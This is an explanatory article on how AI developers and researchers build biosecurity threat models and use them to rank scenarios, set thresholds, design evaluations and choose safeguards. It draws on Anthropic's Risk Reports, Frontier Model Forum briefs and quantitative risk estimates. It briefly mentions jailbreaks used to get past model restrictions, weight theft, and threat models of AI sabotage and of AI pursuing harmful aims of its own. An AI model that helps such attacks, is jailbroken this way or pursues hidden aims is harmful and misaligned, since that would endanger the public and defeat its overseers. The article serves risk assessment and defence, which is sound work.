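# Biosecurity threat modelling for AI: how scenarios guide evaluations and safeguards

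## What is a biosecurity threat model, and what is it for?

A biosecurity threat model for AI is a structured account of who could use an AI model to cause biological harm, what general route they could take, how the model could help them, and what the consequences could be. Companies that build advanced AI models use these accounts to decide which risks matter most, what to test for, and which protections to build. Governments and independent researchers also use them, partly to judge whether the companies have done enough.

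Biosecurity is older and broader than threat modelling for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines biosecurity as the policies, practices and measures that protect humans, animals, plants and ecosystems from harmful toxins and pathogens, whether these arise naturally or someone introduces them deliberately. Threat models for AI deal mostly with the deliberate case, in which someone seeks an AI model's help to hurt people.

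An analyst can build a threat model by looking at what an AI model does well and projecting how someone might misuse it, or by starting with a catastrophe and asking what an attacker would need to cause it and which of those things the attacker would lack. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes both approaches and recommends combining them. That seems right, because an analyst who starts only from abilities will find every good biology score alarming, and one who starts only from familiar catastrophes may overlook new threats.

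### The basic terms

A threat scenario is a specific combination of actor, aim, route and outcome, and a threat model usually contains several. The threat actor is the person, group or state assumed to attempt the harm. Analysts describe actors by skill, resources and time, because these determine how much an AI model could help them. Two kinds of scenario recur in published work: known-weapon scenarios, in which a less skilled actor produces a known agent, and novel-weapon scenarios, in which a well-resourced actor develops a new one.

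Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI model than with a stated baseline of other resources. Suppose half of a group of volunteers complete a harmless planning exercise with ordinary internet search, and three quarters of a similar group complete it with both search and an AI model. The uplift is a factor of 1.5, or 25 percentage points. If the comparison group also had an experienced tutor, the same model might provide no uplift, so an uplift figure means little without its baseline.

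Marginal risk is the risk one model adds to what would exist without it. It can be low even when uplift over the internet is high, for instance if a rival already offers an equally capable model to everyone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore considers, for each threat, both the marginal risk of Anthropic's own systems and an "absolute" risk, meaning the risk the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The absolute measure matters because if each company counts only the risk it adds to that of its rivals, the risk from all of them can gradually rise, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

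An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or help people do. In a December 2024 brief, the Frontier Model Forum sorted biological evaluations into three main types. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. In red-team exercises, people (often experts) probe a model the way an attacker would. Controlled studies compare people who have the model with people who have other resources, to measure uplift directly.

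Safeguards are measures that make misuse harder. A developer can limit access to a model, monitor accounts, train the model to refuse certain requests, and run classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It can also secure the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Other safeguards, such as screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, are mostly outside the developer's control. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2025 brief on misuse calls these "societal".

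General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, handle many sorts of task. AI-enabled biological tools are specialised models trained on biological data to give scientists predictions or designs. Refusal training and similar safeguards are common for language models, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that they exist only in theory for biological tools, partly because it is hard to define a dangerous output.

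Threat scenarios also differ between general-purpose models and specialised biological tools. General-purpose models can explain and troubleshoot, so the usual worry is that they enable more people to attempt to cause harm. Many advanced biological tools require real expertise, so the worry is more that they enable capable actors to cause worse harm than before. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) calls these two concerns lowering barriers to entry and raising the ceiling of harm. They no longer map neatly onto the two technologies, because AI agents, which are general-purpose models that can plan and use software with little supervision, can already choose and operate some biological tools for a user.

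### Where the practice came from

The Frontier Model Forum traces threat modelling for AI to cybersecurity and national security. Biosecurity policy had its own version, which grew out of the difficulty of making biological weapons work. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025), a review article, notes that several nations put substantial resources into weapons programmes during the Second World War, but technical and logistical hurdles often prevented successful deployment. If causing harm takes many steps, and an attempt can fail at any of them, a government can place a different obstacle at each.

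US oversight of legitimate research already works somewhat like this. Institutions review certain projects before they begin, federal funders attach safety conditions to grants, and anyone who holds particular high-risk pathogens or toxins must register.

In *Anticipating Biological Risk* (2024), Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), turned this way of thinking into a toolkit for policymakers. The toolkit appeared about a year after AI developers published their first safety frameworks, but it collects recommendations from a biosecurity community with decades of research behind it.

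Batalis follows two scenarios, one in which a malicious actor sets out to cause harm with a pathogen or toxin, and one in which scientists doing legitimate research have an accident. Both have a planning and design phase followed by a physical execution phase, which begins when the plan is turned into something physical. Batalis matches policies to the stages within each phase. Better methods for tracing the source of an outbreak might deter an attacker at the start. Safeguards on AI models belong to the planning phase. In the physical phase, intelligence and police work address the attacker, laboratory safety rules address the accident, and public health preparedness helps whatever the cause.

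Comparing the scenarios reveals gaps that are hard to see in a list of policies. For example, most US research oversight depends on federal funding, so privately funded work largely escapes it. The comparison also shows that AI is only part of the risk, since pathogens and toxins can cause harm without it. Batalis treats model safeguards as one tool among many.

The toolkit is incomplete for an AI developer's purposes, though. It describes the attacker's route in detail but contains little detail about the attacker, and Batalis leaves the distinction between states and other attackers to later work. It also doesn't define which outcomes count as concerning. Batalis found no comprehensive understanding of this anywhere, and argued that the lack of a clear risk framework makes it harder to prioritise threats and to design and test safeguards against them.

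### Why a developer needs one

AI developers faced the same problem. In late 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier AI frameworks, which set out how a company will identify and manage the most severe risks from its models. By mid-2025, more than a dozen leading firms had published one, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The core commitment in these frameworks is that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, the company will assess it further, add safeguards or hold it back. Without a threat model, a company has no principled way to choose that level or the response to it.

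A threat model helps evaluators choose what to test. A capable general-purpose model knows a great deal of biology, nearly all of it useful to students, doctors and vaccine researchers. Testing all of it would be impractical and would reveal little about danger. The threat model directs testing to the bottleneck, a step that most actors in the scenario fail, because help there changes the outcome and help elsewhere may not. The same reasoning can remove whole subjects from the list. Anthropic used to group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, then narrowed its main analysis to chemical and biological ones, reasoning that knowledge can speed up their development much more, whereas access to materials holds back radiological and nuclear weapons.

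How capable a model must be to cause concern also depends on who is using it. A model that explains what every specialist already knows could help a beginner a lot but a specialist hardly at all. Most developers now use roughly the same test, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise compared with other available resources. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) documents this convergence and the lack of an agreed meaning for "significant". A threat model clarifies what developers are judging, but they must still decide what counts as significant.

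Whether a safeguard is good enough depends on whom it must stop. Batalis points out that chatbot guardrails may deter less motivated users even where a committed one could get past them. A filter might be adequate against an impulsive individual but nearly useless against a state that can steal the model's weights.

Developers are already making these decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how several developers released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. The focus on novices matters because the same test results might have led to a different decision if the companies had worried only about experts.

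If a threat model is wrong, the evaluations and safeguards based on it will share the error. A company could carefully test for an ability that was never the bottleneck and be falsely reassured by the result. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from past rates of component failure, but AI developers have no such record. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that they work from limited evidence and that their estimates are mostly qualitative or based on expert opinion. Scenarios should therefore be treated as provisional, but they are still worth writing down, because a developer who tests and builds safeguards without a written scenario is still assuming one that nobody else can inspect.

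### From scenario to revision

Put in order, the work runs through seven steps.

1. Analysts write scenarios, each with an actor, an aim, a general route and an outcome.
2. They rank the scenarios, broadly by how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, because nobody can prepare for all of them.
3. The developer turns the scenarios at the top into capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of model ability at which it says it will assess further or add safeguards.
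4. Evaluators test whether a model has reached a threshold, often through proxy tasks, which are harmless but need similar skills to the dangerous ones.
5. If the model has reached it, or the developer cannot rule that out, the developer adds safeguards that match the actor in the scenario.
6. Reviewers, ideally including some from outside the company, check whether the safeguards hold and whether the developer has judged the remaining risk soundly.
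7. The developer revises the scenarios as models improve and as evidence of real misuse comes in.

Anthropic organises its *Risk Report* in much this way. For each threat it sets out the threat model, the abilities of its current models, its safeguards, an overall judgement of risk and its plans for monitoring. The February 2026 edition was the first under the current version of its framework, and Anthropic expected to publish a new report every three to six months.

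In practice, many biological evaluations existed before anyone had systematically worked out which threat scenarios they covered. When the Frontier Model Forum published its classification of these evaluations at the end of 2024, it listed more than a dozen existing studies and model reports, and named mapping specific threat models onto the classification as a next step.

Threat modelling continues after a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and another for novel ones, CB-2. It already treats several Claude models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside check on one such model, therefore concentrates on CB-2, which depends on whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully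 speed them up. The reviewers urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 evaluations with third parties and to carry out independent risk assessments.

Real cases can also inform revisions to a threat model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Biological misuse is one of its seven areas, and Anthropic says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the biological part consists of five case studies, and the people involved were researchers whose work could have aided weapons development. Five cases from one company's monitoring cannot show who the typical actor is, but they count against assuming that the user is always a beginner.

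### The Frontier Model Forum

Much of the shared vocabulary in this area comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which launched in July 2023. Its early members were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's list of *Publications*. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page lists the group's aims as a shared understanding of threat models, safety evaluations and mitigations, along with common approaches to thresholds. Without a shared vocabulary, one company's claims about "uplift" might refer to a novice with a year to spare and another's to a trained biologist, so neither the claims nor the reassurance they offer would be comparable.

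The Forum influences individual companies' decisions. An expert workshop it organised informed Anthropic's biological threat models, and it has supported new tests through a grant programme, the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* (2025) describes one of these tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The Forum also consults academics and officials, but it is an industry body, and when it reports a consensus on thresholds, the firms that agree are largely those whose products the thresholds would restrict.

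The workstream also deliberately withholds some of what it knows. A detailed account of how AI could help an attacker might help one (an information hazard) or draw attention to the idea (an attention hazard). Domain experts therefore review the workstream's material before release, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes three tiers of disclosure, with only some findings released to the public. This caution is reasonable, but it means outsiders usually see only the outline of a threat model and have to take on trust the details they would need to test it.

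## What does a published threat scenario contain?

The scenarios that developers and institutes publish are short, often a page or two each, and describe the biology only in general terms. They consist mainly of assumptions about an attacker, a weapon and the help a model could give. Some list these assumptions under fixed headings, while others leave important ones, such as how much time the attacker has, to a different part of the document.

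Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* answers the same five questions about each of its four threat models: what the threat is, what role AI plays, how large the impact could be, how likely it is, and why it deserves priority. Two of the threat models concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. Because the questions are the same each time, readers can easily spot an answer that lacks substance.

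### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic's two weapons models differ in nearly every answer.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Moderately resourced actors, such as teams with expert backing |
| Weapon | Known chemical or biological weapons | Weapons engineered to do more damage than anything comparable seen so far, including natural pandemics |
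| What AI adds | Could raise novices to the level of experts | Does the work of a team of world-class experts |
| Size of impact | Catastrophic, with COVID-19 as one guide to the cost | Potentially far beyond COVID-19 |
| Likelihood | Past attacks were rare and caused limited casualties, but AI could materially raise the odds | Each step is plausible, but the whole sequence is highly unlikely |
| Overall risk, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

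The known-weapon model starts from the fact that people with modest means sometimes attempt mass murder, for reasons that aren't always known. Anthropic reasons that they could kill far more people if they had a chemical or biological weapon. AI matters here if it helps them well beyond what the public internet offers. The scenario therefore depends on how large the skill gap is between a novice and an expert, and how much of it a model can close with words. Anthropic is unsure about both, because it doesn't know how skilled the likely attackers are, and the experts it draws on disagree about how much tacit knowledge (practical skill usually learned by doing) matters.

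Anthropic conveys the possible scale by citing estimates of what COVID-19 cost, including a United Nations forecast of nearly $8.5 trillion in lost output over 2020 and 2021. These figures show how much damage a pandemic can do, but not that a novice with a known agent could start one, which is the harder part of the claim to establish. Anthropic also asks how much of the harm to attribute to AI, a question that a damage estimate can easily obscure. The answer depends on how much the model helped or sped up the attacker, and on what the attacker would have done without it.

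In the novel-weapon threat model, the attacker already has some expertise and money. Anthropic has in mind weapons programmes that break international agreements, and cites a US State Department report as evidence that some exist in secret. The AI would help such a programme generate hypotheses, design a weapon and improve it. For a catastrophe to happen, someone must make a well-resourced attempt, it must succeed, and the weapon must then be released. Anthropic counts accidental release as well as deliberate use, so the scenario also covers programmes whose sponsors never meant to use the weapon.

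Anthropic rates the risk from novel weapons higher than the risk from known ones, even though it calls the novel-weapon scenario highly unlikely. This is partly because its rating of very low for known weapons takes its safeguards into account. Its case on novel weapons relies instead on the limited abilities of its models, because in February it had not yet extended its strongest safeguards to all the uses involved. Novel weapons could also do more damage, and the risk from them is more uncertain.

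Anthropic's description of the novel-weapon attacker is also loose, referring in different places to "moderately resourced" actors, "moderately well-resourced programs" and "already well-resourced actors". A secret state programme and a small, privately funded team would both fit that range, but they probably lack different things. The team may be unable to recruit a particular specialist, while the state may already have the specialists and want faster results. The same model could therefore give them very different amounts of uplift.

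### Time and access

The five questions don't cover how long the attacker has, which Anthropic addresses later, when it explains which attacks on its safeguards worry it most. It expects the main known-weapon scenario to involve biological processes that take months. A non-expert would probably need substantial guidance throughout, in dozens of queries over weeks or months.

If an attacker needs help for months, a brief lapse in a safeguard does limited damage, and a developer can concentrate on lapses that last. Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might instead draw up a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It is unsure whether this would work, but expects that someone with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing help. If short sessions turn out to give significant uplift, Anthropic would be less confident that its safeguards reduce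 the risk. The assumption that attackers need months of help could also become less reliable over time, since a more capable model can fit more useful guidance into one session.

The scenario also covers how the attacker gets access to the model. Anthropic divides the known-weapon scenario into eight variants according to how the attacker gets help. In the one it considers most likely, the attacker uses a publicly known jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's restrictions. In others, the attacker exploits the account of a trusted customer or steals the model's weights. Anthropic redacted one variant entirely. The published scenario therefore has more detail about how someone might reach the model than about what they would do with its answers. That is sensible for a public document, but it leaves an outside biologist with little to check.

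Anthropic also assumes that attackers want the kinds of help its models already refuse to give. Anthropic says these refusals cover a broad range of requests, which makes the assumption safer. But the scenario would still miss an attacker using an approach that the people who set that range hadn't thought of.

The company lists some developments that would make it reconsider the threat model: a change in how long an attacker needs access, how many potential attackers there are, or how complex the route to a weapon is. Published scenarios would be more useful if they all included such a list, because readers would know which news should make the authors reconsider.

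### The unfinished half

The novel-weapon threat model was much less developed than the table suggests. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most to a novel-weapon programme, so it was not withholding those details for safety. It also called the threat model inherently difficult to connect to tests of what an AI model can do.

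An underspecified scenario can make test results hard to interpret. On SecureBio's questions about creative engineering with harmless biological agents, Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, scored 0.603, while people with PhDs scored 0.14. Anthropic treated this as a weak signal because nobody had established what score would correspond to real danger. A well-specified scenario might have allowed a firmer conclusion. The evaluations for this threat model gave only general indications of risk.

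In May 2026, Anthropic changed the novel-weapon threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that governs its Risk Reports. Anthropic said the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". Its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists the updated threshold among the changes since the previous edition.

In the new version, Anthropic looks only at whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, according to the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* describes the question similarly, as whether a well-resourced team could use a model to replace the extremely specialised expertise that a novel weapon requires. In the February version, the model added the equivalent of a strong team to a large project. The revised scenario gives evaluators something more definite to test because it specifies a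 bottleneck, the shortage of a few kinds of specialist.

The revised scenario could lead evaluators to overlook other kinds of help. thezvi considers it a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. The February results partly support this worry. Experts who probed Claude Opus 4.6 generally agreed that it increased the speed and breadth of research, but they found that it could not consistently produce new biological insights. A programme that already has its specialists might value speed most. MCNAIR's reviewers count a meaningful speed-up of expert researchers as relevant, so the revised scenario may be less narrow than thezvi's summary suggests. Anthropic will need to be clear about whether the scenario covers such speed-ups, because a model could make experts much faster well before it could replace one.

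The August report is also structured differently from February's, which had separate sections for known and novel weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside explanation of the August report, counts chemical and biological weapons as one of three threat models. It describes this model as less formalised than the one on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue harmful aims of their own. For misalignment, Anthropic sets out definitions and eight numbered claims, including that its threat modelling is sufficient.

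thezvi reports that in Section 4 of the August edition, Anthropic retrospectively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low". That section covers chemical and biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Since Anthropic had already rated the novel-weapon risk as low, the change presumably applies to known weapons, the scenario that looked more complete in February.

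### Stories about particular attackers

Two years before Anthropic's report, *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues, 2024) used a more concrete format. It contains seven vignettes, each about a particular kind of actor with a particular goal. Researchers at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, wrote it for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. In one vignette a "dabbler" seeks a traditional pathogen, and in another terrorists and other violent non-state actors do. In a third, a disgruntled graduate student develops an enhanced agent. The other four are about nation states, which develop enhanced agents, a novel agent, a toxin made through engineered biological pathways, and modifications to human performance.

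The vignettes are based on three classes of biological agent. Traditional agents have been weaponised before or are naturally suited to it. Enhanced agents are existing ones modified to be more dangerous, and novel agents don't exist in nature. Each class requires more skill and resources from an attacker than the one before. LaLonde and colleagues thought that an individual or small team could in principle manage a traditional agent, but that a novel one would take significant resources and cutting-edge expertise.

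The middle class doesn't fit neatly into a division between known and novel weapons. Anthropic puts deliberately engineered versions of known weapons in its novel-weapon model, but that model is about damage far beyond COVID-19. Many enhanced agents might be worse than the original without coming near that level, so they would fit neither of Anthropic's scenarios.

MITRE's vignettes also have a narrower scope. A biological weapon needs an agent and a way to deliver it, and LaLonde and colleagues considered only how AI affects the agent. This kept their analysis manageable, but a scenario that ends when the agent exists can't be used to estimate how many people an attack would harm. Many attempts could fail at delivery. Anthropic's scenarios include deployment, at least in principle, so MITRE's attackers have an easier task.

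The vignettes' descriptions of actors and agents are less dated than the accompanying judgements about how much AI could help the actors. In early 2024, LaLonde and colleagues judged that in certain circumstances chatbots helped research about as much as an ordinary web search, and that AI was highly unlikely to give dramatic capabilities to an unskilled person. Since then, several developers, including Anthropic, have added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would significantly help novices. The MITRE researchers had expected something like this and recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year.

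### Environment, threat and capability

Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI developed a framework that breaks each threat into three parts instead of telling a story. The parts are the environment in which a model operates, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this breakdown to seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, and models that copy themselves.

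The triplet leads to two kinds of boundary. Red lines are outcomes the lab considers unacceptable. Yellow lines are concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes and serve as early warnings. A developer can release a green-zone model as usual and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The developer should stop work on a red-zone model or withdraw it until the risk is low enough.

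Including the environment explicitly is an advantage because the same attacker with the same capability poses a different threat depending on how the developer released the model. Once people can download a model and run it themselves, its developer can't monitor their accounts or block their requests. Shanghai AI Lab classed 13 of the 18 models it tested as open-source. Anthropic can leave much of this unsaid because it mostly offers its models through services it controls, and it treats exceptions, such as the theft of weights, as variants.

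The triplet does not include likelihood, however. It identifies what must come together for a threat to materialise, but not how often that might happen or how long it would take. For some purposes this omission is honest, because so little is known about the odds. But developers can't use the triplet alone to tell a scenario that is merely possible from one that deserves a large share of their effort.

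Shanghai AI Lab's biological scenarios were also incomplete. In its own method, the yellow line is supposed to be a concrete threat scenario. But in July 2025, the lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it concluded that any stronger claim would require detailed threat modelling. Seven months later, Anthropic made much the same admission about novel weapons. In both cases, evaluators had test scores before they had a detailed account of what the scores meant for an attacker.

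### Who falls between the scenarios

Anthropic's two scenarios each pair a level of attacker capability with a type of weapon, though the two don't have to go together. An attacker with little skill makes a known weapon, and one with expert backing makes a new one. Both combinations are plausible, and using only two simplifies the analysis. But neither covers MITRE's disgruntled graduate student, a trained person working alone on an enhanced agent, who has too much skill for the first scenario and too few resources for the second.

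The biological misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The idea of raising novices to expert level doesn't fit such users well, since a working scientist may already have the knowledge and want to work faster.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* describes uplift more broadly, in terms of speed, scale and depth. The known-weapon scenario is almost entirely about depth, meaning things a novice could not otherwise do. If it also covered speed and scale, it could include skilled people who use a model to save months of work, but their use would be harder to tell from ordinary research.

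Anthropic will also consider smaller groups and individuals in its novel-weapon scenario if AI becomes capable enough to make that threat plausible. This order is reasonable, but it relies on someone noticing in time that attackers no longer need the resources the scenario assumes. A model that supplies scarce expertise reduces what an attacker needs at the start, so the two scenarios should become harder to tell apart as models improve.

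Neither Anthropic nor MITRE has a scenario in which a state makes a known weapon, probably because a state could do this without AI and a model would add little. Leaving it out makes sense for a developer, which mostly wants to know what its own models change, but a health ministry preparing for an attack would need to include it.

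## How are scenarios ranked?

Leaving out states that make known weapons is already a ranking decision, because it excludes scenarios in which the harm could be enormous but AI would add little. In most ranking methods, analysts extend this reasoning by estimating how likely a scenario is and how much harm it would do, then how much either would change if the attacker had AI.

### The risk triplet

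The standard tool is a triplet of scenario, probability and consequence. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, writes two triplets for each scenario, one without AI and one with it:

(Sᵢ, Pᵢ, Cᵢ) and (Saᵢ, Paᵢ, Caᵢ)

- Sᵢ is scenario number i on a list of N scenarios.
- Pᵢ is the probability that the attacker completes every step of it.
- Cᵢ is the consequence, such as the number of deaths.
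- Saᵢ, Paᵢ and Caᵢ are the same three things when the attacker also uses AI.

Multiplying probability by consequence gives the expected harm of a scenario, so AI's contribution to it is:

(Paᵢ × Caᵢ) − (Pᵢ × Cᵢ)

AI adds risk if it increases a scenario's likelihood or harm, unless the other falls by more. Shanghai AI Lab's triplet leaves out likelihood, so it can't be used to compare these changes.

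Walsh divides each scenario into five steps (ideation, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery) and multiplies their probabilities to get P, the chance of success. As an illustration, Walsh uses data from an OpenAI study in which 100 people completed five written planning tasks, half using only the internet and half also using a chatbot. Biosecurity experts scored each answer for accuracy from 0 to 10. Walsh uses these scores as stand-ins for the five probabilities and simulates all five steps 10,000 times. P averages 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it. If a successful attack kills a notional 100,000 people, the expected harm is 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, so AI adds 1,200 expected deaths.

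These figures are not forecasts, because a written plan that scores seven out of ten does not give anyone a 70% chance of carrying it out. Walsh notes that planning and doing are different abilities. Multiplying the scores can also turn differences that might be noise into a large estimate of risk. Here, a gain of a little over a quarter at each step more than triples the overall probability, even though OpenAI's researchers found no statistically significant benefit from the chatbot.

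Probability and consequence also affect each other. A more dangerous agent may be harder to obtain, which makes success less likely. A more alarming outbreak may prompt a stronger public health response, which limits the harm. Walsh therefore suggests changing only one term at a time. Walsh also suggests assuming, until someone shows otherwise, that AI-assisted and traditional engineering can produce equally harmful results, so that AI changes only the probability.

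That assumption fits awkwardly with Anthropic's novel-weapon scenario, which involves damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The two are compatible if the analyst's list includes weapons that almost nobody could develop today. For those weapons, the probability without AI is close to zero, and AI contributes by raising it. An analyst who lists only what attackers can already do would miss the scenario.

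### Why pandemic threats come first

Developers mostly rank scenarios qualitatively. Anthropic defines expected damages as the probability of each harm times its size, summed over harms, but it only sometimes estimates this total, and then roughly. Otherwise it reasons informally about which threats combine high likelihood with high damage. It also considers whether AI has a clear role beyond that of other technologies, whether the threat looks plausible given past attacks, and how much warning there would be.

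Anthropic currently ranks biological agents with pandemic potential first among chemical and biological threats. The harm could be so large that the expected damage is substantial even if very few people try. AI could also help attackers significantly, because a lack of knowledge and skill is part of what stops them now. Robust defences are hard to build, and an attack might come without early warning.

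Chemical weapons rank lower mainly because of scale. Anthropic thinks chemical attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, giving the authorities chances to detect them first. Radiological and nuclear weapons could also do enormous harm, but Anthropic left these weapons out of its 2026 analysis because materials are the main obstacle and AI therefore contributes little. It still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

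*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives figures that support putting pandemics first. Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, cites historical data in which the average epidemic killed about 300,000 people. If AI raised the annual chance of such an event by half a percentage point, expected deaths would rise by 1,500 a year. Biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, which mostly involved agents that don't cause pandemics, killed nine people. Attacks of that kind would cause more than 1,000 expected deaths a year only if there were more than ten a year, each killing over 100 people. Righetti allows one exception, the industrial-scale use of a non-contagious agent, but thinks it is probably beyond a lone attacker.

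In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues rank scenarios similarly for specialised biological tools. They want evaluators to start with abilities that could help someone create transmissible agents capable of causing pandemics in people, or similar events in animals and plants. They argue that testing for every possible accident or misuse would be very difficult, and that outbreaks of non-transmissible agents are self-limiting. They acknowledge that this departs from traditional biosafety, which focuses more on common, less serious accidents.

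Pannu and colleagues also advise against building evaluations around specific pathogens or threat scenarios. They cite an earlier expert panel's conclusion that it is futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology. Yet their own ranking uses part of a scenario, because it specifies an outcome but not the attacker or the route. This keeps evaluators from focusing on the wrong plot, but without a specified attacker, they can't tell whether a model's help would make much difference.

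### From a test result to a number of deaths

Righetti tried to fill in the missing probabilities for a single scenario, which he calls "lone wolf epidemic terrorism". The attacker is one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Righetti estimates the expected deaths per year by multiplying six factors:

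A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money. L is the share of them who could make a known virus under good laboratory conditions, and O is the share of those who would also succeed outside such conditions. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. He then supposes that a future AI system raises the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus by ten percentage points in a controlled trial, and that it helps people write attack plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory. The figures assume no extra safeguards.

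| Factor (biology PhDs / STEM graduates / others) | Baseline | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Unchanged |
| L: laboratory success | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
| O: success outside it | 67% / 26% / 26% | Unchanged |
| R: would try, per million per year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| E: becomes an epidemic | 20% | Unchanged |
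| D: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Unchanged |
| **Annual chance of an epidemic** | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| **Expected deaths per year** | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. The totals come from simulations that draw each factor from a range, so the rows don't multiply out exactly. Righetti's tables label O as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but he uses it as a success rate.

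Ranking attackers by total risk gives a different answer here from ranking them by how much AI adds to that risk. At the baseline, biology PhDs pose the greatest risk despite their small numbers, with a 0.35% annual chance of an attack, compared with 0.1% for STEM graduates. The AI system increases the number of people able to make a virus from 89,000 to 981,000, and nearly all the newcomers lack a biology PhD. A police force worried about attacks today might therefore focus on trained biologists, while an AI developer has more reason to focus on novices. The chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, less than the elevenfold rise in capable people, because Righetti assumes the newcomers are less inclined to try.

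The result depends partly on people's willingness to attempt an attack, which no laboratory trial could measure. Righetti assumes that more people would try if they knew AI made success more likely, so he doubles R for everyone without a biology doctorate. If he raises only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates, to 10%, the estimate stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If he raises only their willingness to try, to one in a million, it stays below 33,000. With both changes, it exceeds 100,000. A developer that measures ability but treats intent as fixed could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

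Righetti also considers a system that can help discover new pandemic agents. The annual chance of an epidemic rises slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths jump to 52,000. Most of that jump comes from the single assumption that the average epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million. Walsh advised leaving out this kind of change in consequence until there was evidence for it, and here it is large enough to decide the ranking.

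Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined median estimate for the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and for expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. These figures are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. The reviewers disagreed so much that some of their ranges didn't overlap. Among the subject experts alone, the median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

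Anthropic cites Righetti's report when it says that AI could materially raise the odds of a chemical or biological attack, though it notes that the methods remain very uncertain.

### Asking forecasters directly

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the overall risk directly, without multiplying separate estimates. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if AI models reached certain abilities.

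In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. A scenario's rank can therefore depend on whether the analyst accounts for safeguards, which Righetti's table leaves out.

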